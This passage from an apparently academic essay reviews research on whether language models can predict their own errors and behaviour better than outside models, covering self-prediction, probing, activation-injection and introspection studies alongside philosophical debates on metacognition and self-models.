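Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a much larger self-advantage, but they tested predictions of behaviour, not of correctness. They asked a model what it would do if it received a certain prompt, then checked by giving it that prompt separately. To stop the model from simply responding to the prompt, they asked about a property of the response, such as the second character of the word it would use to continue a list of animals. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

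Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models to predict that behaviour from the same number of examples. The table gives accuracy on six datasets kept out of training.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
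|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The self-advantage is almost 15 percentage points. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain its poor predictions of Llama's behaviour. Lack of data doesn't seem to explain them either, since Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-advantage of only 0.8 points.

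The predictions also contained information missing from the training data. If a model would continue a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character would be "a" 70% of the time, but the training example would give only "a", not its probability. On animal lists, the gap between Llama's predicted probabilities and its actual behaviour averaged 23.0 points before training, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training.

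Binder and colleagues also took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This extra training contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. In Fu and colleagues' similar experiment on knowledge, however, a model became less accurate at judging which questions it could answer as it learned new facts.

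The contrast may arise because a model's behaviour depends only on the model, while the correctness of its answers also depends on the world. Binder and colleagues suggest that a network predicts its behaviour by self-simulation, in which it internally works out what it would answer and then derives the property to be predicted from that answer. But a model that works out that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia must still recognise that this is wrong, and if it could, it would probably have answered Canberra. Self-simulation could still help predict errors if the network also registers how strongly it prefers one answer to others.

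Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on long responses. For example, they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because a network can't compose a whole story internally before it answers. The self-advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a model would switch its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

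### Generalized correctness models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the cross-prediction test to errors. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number and width of layers, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

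Xiao and colleagues present this comparison as evidence that models have little self-knowledge. However, Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would be right about 78% of the time. The AUROCs are more informative, because such a predictor would have an AUROC of only 0.5.

| Base model | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
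|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the predictors saw only the question, the self-advantage was 0.0125, almost the same as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. In Xiao and colleagues' results for smaller models, it was 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B and 0.005 when the same model was paired with Qwen3-8B. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so any one of these results could be noise. They are all positive, which is weak evidence for a real but very small effect.

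When the predictors also saw the base model's answer, the self-advantage fell to about −0.017. Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did, probably because it is more accurate (83.5% on MMLU) and can more often recognize a wrong answer. Models may even be worse at checking their own answers, as Kadavath and colleagues' models seemed to be. In a comparison of five small models without further training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but it did worse on its own answers (0.794) than on the other models' (0.819 to 0.844).

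#### Learning from many models' records

Xiao and colleagues argue that a predictor's success depends more on which records it has learned from than on whether it is predicting itself. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, the generalized correctness model, on eight models' records at once, and eight specialist copies on one model's record each. All of these predictors saw the answers. The generalized model did better than the specialists for all eight models, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average.

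One of the eight was Qwen3-8B itself, for which the specialist reached 0.835 and the generalized model 0.867. Both predictors began as Qwen3-8B and were trained on its record, so this doesn't compare a model with an outsider. The generalized model was also trained on eight times as many examples. But the gap suggests that other models' mistakes help to predict Qwen3-8B's, as they would if models tended to fail for the same reasons.

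The result for Llama3-70B is a better test of an outside predictor. The generalized model has about a ninth of Llama's parameters, but it predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama trained on its own record. By Song and colleagues' definition, Llama has no privileged access to whether an answer it has already written is correct, because an outside process that uses less computation is more reliable.

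The generalized model learned only a little about individual models. It predicted the errors of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, better than a specialist trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853). When the predictor saw only the question and the letter of the chosen answer, removing the base model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The generalized model also transferred from MMLU to TriviaQA, where its AUROC matched that of a specialist trained on TriviaQA. However, its probabilities were badly calibrated until Xiao and colleagues adjusted them using 5% of the TriviaQA data.

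Blandfort and Pawar also found that the behavioural record mattered more than which model read it. They showed models their own measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in the others. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own history than with another model's.

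### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets can hide models' privileged access to their own correctness, because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. The models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, agreed on correctness (both right or both wrong) for about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations indicate whether Gemma will succeed, then on about 80% of factual questions they also indicate whether Llama will. A probe on Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's errors without any information about Llama.

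To look for hidden privileged access, Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each base model's errors before it answered. Self-probes used the base model's own activations at the end of the question, and outside probes used another model's. Both were trained on the base model's record of right and wrong answers. The tests used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K).

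On the full test sets, the self-probes had no reliable lead. A version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B compared each self-probe with the best outside probe, using AUROC averaged over layers. On factual questions, the differences ranged from −0.014 to 0.021. Only Gemma's self-probe had a clear lead, and Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models. This suggests that Gemma represents the questions better, not that its activations contain special information about its own errors.

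Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows how much higher the self-probe's AUROC was than the best outside probe's. Asterisks mark statistically significant leads.

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.023 | 0.032* | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | 0.034* | 0.018* | 0.015* | 0.022* |
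| HotpotQA | 0.025* | 0.020* | 0.015* | 0.015* |
| MATH | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

The self-probes led on nearly all the factual comparisons and on none of the MATH ones. On factual questions, their advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. Early layers mainly process the wording, which is the same for every model, while later layers draw on facts that a particular model has stored. In mathematics, no depth gave a consistent advantage. On GSM1K, the outside probes did better at most depths, although each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

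The leads are small, and the self-probes have low accuracy on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues also express each lead as a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. Using only the best layer instead of the average would have raised Gemma's lead to 0.081, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results tends to exaggerate such differences.

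The self-probes seem to work largely by detecting how familiar the model is with a question's subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, performance fell to chance because the word problems depend on how the quantities relate, which a list of nouns leaves out.

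#### The outside probe's handicap

Testing only on disagreements disadvantages the outside probe. It is trained on all the questions, so it learns that the base model is more likely to be right when the other model is right. But on the disagreements, the base model is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so this learned pattern is always reversed.

In the earlier example with 100 questions, models A and B are both right on 60, both wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on 10. Suppose B's activations contain information only about whether B will be right. A probe on B's activations then predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.76 on all 100 questions. On the 20 questions where only one model is right, its AUROC is 0, because the probe rates A as more likely to be right on the 10 questions A gets wrong than on the 10 A gets right.

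Now suppose A's activations show only how hard each question is for models in general. A's self-probe then scores 0.5 on the disagreements. It still beats the outside probe by 0.5, even though A has no privileged access, because the whole lead comes from the information B's activations carry about B's own success. A lead on the disagreements is therefore evidence that at least one of the models carries information about its own success, but that model may not be the one whose self-probe scored higher.

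Some of Ashuach and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the self-probe's significant lead over the outside probe implies AUROCs of about 0.49 for the self-probe and 0.46 for the outside probe. Because the self-probe does no better than chance, its lead can't come from useful information about its own model, at least when averaged over layers.

Ashuach and colleagues explain that they did not train the probes on the disagreements alone because an outside probe would then learn to reverse the other model's signal. In the example with A and B, it would predict A's results perfectly. They also consider the objection that disagreements are harder questions, unlike most of the training data. They argue that this should hurt self-probes and outside probes about equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse. This answers the objection about difficulty but not the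 one about the reversed signal, which would also hurt the outside probes more.

A fairer test would separately examine the questions the other model got right and those it got wrong. Within each group the other model's result is constant, so a probe can't gain or lose accuracy by tracking it. Ashuach and colleagues avoid this problem in one comparison, where they trained outside probes on an embedding model. An embedding model converts text into numbers and doesn't answer questions, so it has no right or wrong answers of its own for a probe to track. The self-probes had a small advantage over these probes on the full factual sets and none on mathematics. The factual advantage could still reflect a difference in how well the two networks represent rare facts.

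The contrast between facts and mathematics is more convincing than the size of the lead on facts. If models' activations held information about their own success in mathematics, the disagreement test would have put the outside probes at a disadvantage and produced a lead there too. There was no lead, which suggests that the activations hold little such information. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on what it learned in training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend mostly on the problem.

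### Explaining a model's computations

Models have a clearer advantage at describing how they compute an answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on a network. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the answer changed when they removed it. After both models were trained on records of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly in 83.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 58.1%. In another, they replaced part of Qwen's activations with activations from a different input. Qwen predicted the effect on its output in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%.

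A third task suggests that the advantage comes partly from a model being better able to interpret its own activations than another model's. Li and colleagues took activation patterns from Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe the kinds of text that produce each pattern. Every model received the pattern as input, so none lacked information. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B's scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two Llama models' activations.

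Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. Li and colleagues conclude that models explain a network better the more closely their activations resemble the network's. A closely related model can therefore have much of what looks like privileged access. Even the model trained to explain itself is a related model, because training changed it while the network it described stayed fixed.

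Studies have given conflicting results on whether models explain their own behaviour better than outsiders do. *Introspective Coupling* found that a model trained to explain its own behaviour beat an external explainer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations of the same answers written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and found that a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own.

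### How much an outside network misses

The experiments support a small self-advantage in predicting errors before the model answers, and none afterwards. In the cross-training tests that used only the question, the self-advantage was 0.005 to 0.013 in AUROC. The disagreement tests gave leads of up to 0.034 for factual questions, but the handicap on outside probes probably inflates them. Once the predictor can see the answer, knowledge of the subject matters more than being the same model. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues found large self-advantages, but for simple behaviour and internal computations, which depend on the model alone.

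Whether the small advantage in predicting errors amounts to privileged access depends on how one counts computation. If the base model's run counts, an outside network of similar size is nearly as reliable as the probe before the answer, and a much smaller one can be more reliable afterwards. If only the probe's extra computation counts, the outside network must be tiny for the comparison to be fair. The nearest comparison is Seo and colleagues' experiment, where the probe beat a much smaller question-only predictor by 0.06 to 0.15. Counted this way, the base model has privileged access to its competence because it has already done most of the computation, even though a separate network could recover nearly all the same information with a similar amount of computation.

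## When does predicting one's own failures count as having a self-model?

Whether a system with privileged access to information about itself has a self-model depends on what its internal states represent and how it uses them. For example, a base model could carry clear signs of its coming errors and never act on them, while a separate error predictor could use such signs very effectively without representing anything except which questions to pass on.

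### Four requirements

People who disagree about whether a rejector has a self-model of competence often disagree about how much a self-model requires. The main candidates, from weakest to strongest, are:

- tracking: the system has an internal state that varies with its reliability;
- control: that state also affects what the system does, such as whether it answers;
- second-order content: the state represents something about another of the system's internal states, and doesn't only vary with it;
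- self-attribution: the system represents that other state as its own.

Suppose the mole classifier makes more errors on blurred photographs, and one of its internal features responds to blur. The feature meets the tracking requirement, because its value goes up as accuracy goes down. If the system sends photographs with high values to a dermatologist, it meets the control requirement too. But the feature may represent only that the photograph is blurred. To have second-order content, it would have to represent the classifier's processing as unreliable, whether the cause was blur, a rare type of mole or a damaged layer.

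Self-attribution also requires a system to represent the predicted failures as its own. A language model could read that "model 7" often misreads chest X-rays and defer on every X-ray assigned to model 7 without representing that it is model 7.

The designs described so far mostly meet the two weaker requirements, although some need a developer to connect the prediction to an action.

| Design | State that varies with the base model's reliability | What the state controls |
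|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The highest class probability | Whether the system answers |
| CoDoC | The classifier's score | Whether the system accepts the classifier's answer |
| Jointly trained rejector | The top label score (the defer score varies with the expert's reliability) | Who answers |
| ConfidNet | An estimate computed from the image features | Nothing until a developer adds a threshold |
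| P(IK) head | An estimate computed at the end of the question | Nothing until a developer adds a threshold |
| Assessor | A prediction computed from the input | Whether the base model runs, if the developer sets it up that way |

Even a very simple agent can have both tracking and control. In Hathidara's experiments, step count and output length alone predicted an agent's failures fairly well. An agent that gives up after 30 steps therefore has a state that varies with its chance of success and uses it to decide what to do, but few people would call its step counter a model of its abilities.

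### Does good control require a model?

One argument treats successful control as sufficient for having a self-model. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A rejector regulates a base model's errors. One could argue that if it does this well, it must be a model of the base model, whatever its internals look like, and that any system containing both has an implicit self-model.

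Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than its title. It concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator, in their sense, makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy gives one fixed response to each state.

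The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gives response 1 and sometimes response 2 to the same state, where the two lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes. If two outcomes each have a probability of 0.5, for example, shifting 0.1 of probability from one to the other reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes. It might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

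The "model" in the title is this rule that assigns a response to each state. The rule can be a lookup table, and it doesn't need to resemble the system, predict it or contain parts that correspond to the system's parts. If one response works equally well in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response, and this constant rule still counts as a model.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a rejector because it ranks regulators by the entropy of their outcomes, and predictable outcomes need not be good ones. The deferral system in the example with 1,000 cases gets 5% of them wrong, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits. A system that got every case wrong would have an entropy of zero and would be the better regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard. Replacing entropy with the system's error rate avoids this problem but makes the conclusion almost trivial, because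 the best response to a known state is then the one that causes the fewest errors.

The theorem also fits rejectors poorly because Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of the system itself. For a rejector, that state would be whether the base model and the expert are each right on a given case, which the rejector can't observe. If we treat the inputs as the states instead, the theorem shows only that the simplest optimal rejector makes one fixed decision for each input, which many bad rejectors also do.

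A rejector that consistently catches a base model's errors must carry at least some information about where that model fails. But this shows only that it meets the tracking requirement, which a rejector that has learned only which questions are hard in general can also meet.

### Animals that skip hard questions

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals. In an opt-out test, an animal can answer a question, such as which of nine lines is longest, or press a key to skip it. A right answer earns the best reward, a wrong answer brings a penalty such as a delay, and skipping earns something in between. These are the payoffs in Chow's rule, with skipping as rejection. Rhesus macaques and dolphins have learned to skip in a way that improves their results, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons are unable or unwilling to.

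In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan examines whether such behaviour demonstrates metacognition, the monitoring or evaluation of one's own thinking. An animal might have learned only a rule about lines, such as pressing the key whenever the two longest are nearly equal. Experimenters now check for this by switching to new kinds of question after training. An animal that immediately skips the hard ones can't be relying on the appearance of the old ones.

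Some error predictors would do only moderately well on this check. For example, the probe that Seo and colleagues trained on Llama's activations was much less accurate on new subjects.

Passing the check doesn't settle the matter. As Langland-Hassan explains, the psychologist Josef Perner objects that the animal may be judging only that a question is difficult. That judgement depends on the animal's abilities, but "this room is hot" also depends on the speaker's body, and we don't count it as a thought about the speaker's own mind. Perner and the philosopher Peter Carruthers hold that metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts of mental states, such as belief or uncertainty.

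By this standard, an ordinary rejector has no metacognition, because it can do its job without any concept of belief or error. Perner could hold this view even though the post-hoc rejector in the earlier example defers type B inputs, which most models would find easy. He could say that type B is difficult for this base model in the way that a room is hot for a particular person.

Joëlle Proust, whose 2013 book Langland-Hassan discusses, takes the opposite view. She holds that some animals monitor their own thinking without knowing that they have minds. They do this through what she calls noetic feelings, such as a feeling of uncertainty. In her model, one mechanism gathers evidence for each possible answer until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, and another adjusts the threshold according to past successes and failures.

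A deferral system has a rough counterpart to this second mechanism if its developer tunes the confidence threshold on past cases. The resemblance would be closer if the system adjusted the threshold itself, based on its own results as it worked. An assessor that reads only the input fits Proust's account badly, because it doesn't monitor anything inside the base model.

Langland-Hassan is sympathetic to Proust but doubts that she has answered Perner. One could describe the threshold-adjusting mechanism as finding the level of difficulty at which answering stops being worthwhile, in which case it seems to concern only the task. Proust also denies that noetic feelings represent the content of the animal's own mental states, so it is unclear why they count as metacognitive.

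She could say instead that the feelings do represent such states, without using concepts. Langland-Hassan points out that this would include too much, because the systems that control movement constantly compare predictions with results, so swatting a fly or skipping rope would involve metacognition. The same problem arises with machines, since a video player that lowers the picture quality when its buffer runs low is monitoring and controlling its own processing.

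Langland-Hassan suggests that a sense of difficulty becomes relevant to self-knowledge when it is used to form a belief about what one knows. Some philosophers hold that people find out what they believe by considering the world. To find out whether I believe that it is raining, for example, I consider whether it is raining. Langland-Hassan notes that this doesn't explain how I find out that I have no opinion, since I can't learn that from any fact about the weather. He adds a rule for such cases: if the question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer. Proust considers such procedures shallow, but Langland-Hassan questions whether self-awareness gets much deeper and observes that no nonverbal experiments seem to test for anything more.

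On this account, a rejector that routes X-rays has only one of the two components of self-knowledge. A language model could have both if an internal signal of difficulty led it to conclude that it didn't know the answer. A customer-service assistant that writes "I'm not sure about this" before transferring a conversation may not meet this condition, because it could have learned to write the sentence whenever a customer mentions a refund, without assessing difficulty at all.

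### Confidence in one's own decisions

Perner's objection depends on there being no clear line between judging a question and judging one's own answer to it. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, Fleming (2023) draws such a line by separating uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own decisions, which he calls propositional confidence.

Suppose someone sees a faint line that tilts either clockwise or counterclockwise. Their visual system spreads probability over the possible angles, with 70% on the clockwise side. If they answer "clockwise", their confidence in the answer should be 0.7. If they press the wrong button and answer "counterclockwise", it should be 0.3. Their uncertainty about the line is the same in both cases, so confidence in a decision must also take the decision itself into account. Fleming therefore counts confidence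 in a decision as a form of metacognition, but not sensitivity to uncertainty alone.

Fleming considers the opt-out test ambiguous because an animal can skip a question when the evidence is evenly balanced, without evaluating any decision. In one monkey experiment he describes, activity in part of the parietal cortex predicted which trials the monkeys would skip, even when the stimulus was the same. But the activity reflected the evidence about which way the stimulus was moving, so it could have guided the choice to skip without representing the monkeys' confidence in an answer.

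The distinction also applies to the two kinds of rejector target, because the joint rule depends on uncertainty about the world and the post-hoc rule depends on confidence in the base model's answer. For type B, uncertainty about the world is low, but confidence in the model's answer of 0 should be 0.05. A post-hoc error predictor therefore comes closer to metacognition in Fleming's sense, provided that it represents the answer and hasn't just memorised that type B inputs are risky. If the predictor receives the answer as an input, a developer can check this by changing the answer from 0 to 1. The predicted probability that the answer is correct should then rise from 0.05 to 0.95.

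Fleming also argues that people's confidence draws on a self-model, a set of background beliefs about how their own minds work. Some of these beliefs are misleading. People are more confident that they will remember words in a large font, although the font doesn't improve their memory. In another experiment, giving people false feedback about how their scores compared with other people's changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed.

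Training an error predictor post hoc on a base model's answers gives the system something like a simple set of beliefs about which subjects the base model is weak in. These beliefs could be mistaken. If a developer trained the predictor on falsely graded answers, its predictions would change while the base model's accuracy stayed the same.

The same predictor could work on someone else's errors, but this may matter less than one would expect. Fleming reports evidence that explicit confidence judgements in people correlate with the ability to understand other people's minds, and according to an influential theory, people model themselves with the same resources they use to model others. The correlation didn't appear when people expressed confidence by gambling on their answers, as in many animal experiments.

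Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. People's confidence depends more on the evidence for their choice than on the evidence against it. Fleming describes a simple neural network that developed the same bias when trained to recognise digits and estimate its confidence. Because such a simple network can develop the bias, finding it in both people and networks doesn't show that both have a rich model of themselves.

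### Covarying with a state and being about it

On Fleming's account, some error predictors do more than track and control, but the account leaves open what makes one internal state a representation of another. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) start from the idea that a representation is more than a statistical link. They define higher-order representations as being "about" first-order representations, which are about the outside world. A higher-order representation might encode how noisy or reliable a first-order one is.

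They propose that the brain combines an estimate of the current noise with a learned expectation of how much noise is normal in the circumstances. An error predictor could combine information in the same way. Suppose a base model gets 10% of chest X-rays wrong, and a pattern appears in its activations for 60% of its errors but only 10% of its correct answers. When the pattern appears, the probability of an error is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. This calculation is useful whether or not anything in it is "about" the base model's states in Peters and Azimi Asrari's sense.

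Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the weaker definition of introspection that Song and colleagues rejected. It requires only an accurate report caused by the state it describes. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done this, so they attribute the description to imitation of human writers. But when Gemini correctly inferred from the style of its own responses that its temperature setting was low, they accepted this as a minimal case of introspection.

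If we treat an error predictor's output as a report, this definition separates the designs fairly clearly. ConfidNet's estimate depends causally on the classifier's activations as long as it uses the frozen encoder. An assessor's prediction would not be introspective, because it depends on the base model's past results but not on the model's current internal state.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require much more. The report must rest on privileged access, meaning information that the input alone doesn't provide. It must also come from second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. They argue that a state can vary reliably with another without being about it.

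Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold. If altering the activations usually makes them larger, the report will usually be accurate, and the altered state will have caused it. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, this would apparently be introspection, but Singh and colleagues see no reason to call it self-monitoring. Every computation in a language model uses internal states. For example, a model that classifies the sentiment of a film review reads the answer from its own activations, and nobody takes this as introspection about sentiment.

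They compare the difference to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

#### Detecting altered activations

Singh and colleagues tested their concern on two kinds of experiment. In one, earlier researchers had shown that language models could learn from examples to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels at least as well from the words' initial embeddings, before the network had processed them in context. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. The earlier results therefore don't demonstrate privileged access.

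In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic shifted a model's activations toward a concept and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did, and rarely reported an injection when there was none. The design guarantees that the cause lies inside the network. But only the injected trials were unusual, so a model could have done just as well by noticing that something was odd.

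Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model, in text before the question, that it was obsessed with the concept. With only "injected" and "not injected" to choose from, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive text, although the rates varied widely between concepts. With one version of the prompt, they also let Llama-3.1-70B answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. It then classified 40.2% of the real injections correctly and attributed 37.6% to the prompt. The models seem to react to anything unusual, whether in the text or in the activations.

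Singh and colleagues examine one demanding notion of introspection, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own internal states, and don't conclude that language models lack introspection in general. They accept that it is easier to satisfy the view that people know themselves by inference. They also admit having no direct test for second-order computation. Even a model that could tell injections from manipulated prompts might do so by recognising a typical trace of each.

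#### What would count as evidence of second-order content

Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would make the second-order interpretation more plausible. They suggest that:

- the state should generalise as its supposed content requires, so a representation of abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality;
- other parts of the system should use it as information about the system's processing, for example to hedge or change course;
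- researchers should be able to separate the content from the cue, for example by testing large activations that nobody has altered and altered activations that aren't large.

Existing error predictors do poorly on the first and third of these. The P(IK) head trained on trivia, for example, didn't generalise well to every new task. The judgements Fu and colleagues studied followed a cue, the consistency of a model's answers, even when those answers were always wrong.

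Better performance at predicting its own behaviour doesn't establish that a model has a self-model either. Singh and colleagues accept that the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments may have had privileged access to their own behaviour. But a model can simulate itself by reading a property off the answer it would give, without representing the process that produces that answer.

A self-model might also consist of stored facts instead of live monitoring. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly generated preferences, such as how much the price of a refrigerator matters. The training data never stated these preferences. When the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each factor, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices.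 Singh and colleagues note that the model may have learned facts about its own preferences during training and then recalled them. Recalling facts wouldn't demonstrate monitoring of a present state, but a system that used stored facts about its own abilities to decide what to attempt would fit the working definition of a self-model of competence.

### A signal that appears after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent candidate for a second-order signal. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. They recorded the activations at the line break directly after the first answer, where the network had processed the question and answer but not yet the request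 to check them.

The model accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its second answers raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. A probe on the line-break activations predicted the model's verdict far better than outward signals such as its stated confidence and the probabilities of the words in its answer.

| What the predictor had to foresee | AUROC, outward signals | AUROC, probe |
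|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows concern what the model will say about its answer, not whether the answer is right. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict but at only 0.46 with correctness. The last row, based on 856 questions, concerns success, and there the probe did only modestly better than chance.

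Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. When they scrambled the answer inside the network, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on the d′ scale, where zero means no discrimination. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought it back to 0.89. But removing the line-break signal from an intact network made almost no difference, because the last word of the answer carried much of the same information. The signal is therefore enough to restore much of the model's error detection, but not necessary for it.

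Probes could also read the verdict from activations at some later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect. These activations seem to track the model's verdict without controlling it, so experiments can distinguish tracking from control.

#### Two meanings of "second-order"

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order confidence system, one that bases its confidence on a signal partly separate from the one that chose the answer. They take the term from work by Fleming and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who is also a co-author of their paper. They argue that a system without this separate signal can't detect its own errors, because it always rates its chosen answer highest.

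That argument is right in a limited sense. A system with a single signal can't identify a different answer as more probable. But it can still flag likely errors, as Chow's machine did, when even its best answer has a low probability. For Gemma, the probabilities of the words in the first answer predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's stated confidence at 0.74.

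Singh and colleagues use "second-order" differently, to mean a state that represents another internal state. The line-break signal could be separate from the process that generated the answer and still not meet this definition. It might represent only that "Sydney" is a bad answer to a question about Australia's capital, which is a judgement about Australia rather than about an internal state.

The signal seems to work like the ability to mark anyone's answer. Gemma checked its answer in a new prompt, so it could read the answer's text but no longer had the activations that produced it. Kumaran and colleagues also had GPT-4o write wrong answers, which they presented to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Their probe, trained only on Gemma's own answers, predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong GPT-4o answers with an AUROC of 0.84.

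The evidence that the signal predicts successful corrections is harder to explain in this way, because it concerns what the model can do. The signal improved the prediction of correct second answers even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for how often the model got each question right in 20 separate attempts. But they suggest that the process that judges how well an answer fits the question may also provide evidence about what the right answer is. A network that has ruled out Sydney because Canberra fits better is likely to correct itself, and it doesn't need to represent its own abilities to do so.

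The signal meets the control requirement, at least in the restoration experiment, and it generalises across authors. The experiments don't show that it meets Singh and colleagues' requirement of second-order content. To show that, researchers would have to separate wrong answers from faulty processing, for example by testing whether the signal changes when a disturbed network happens to give the right answer. The experiments don't establish privileged access either, because the question and answer were available as text. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, an outside network that read the same text often predicted a model's errors better than the model did.

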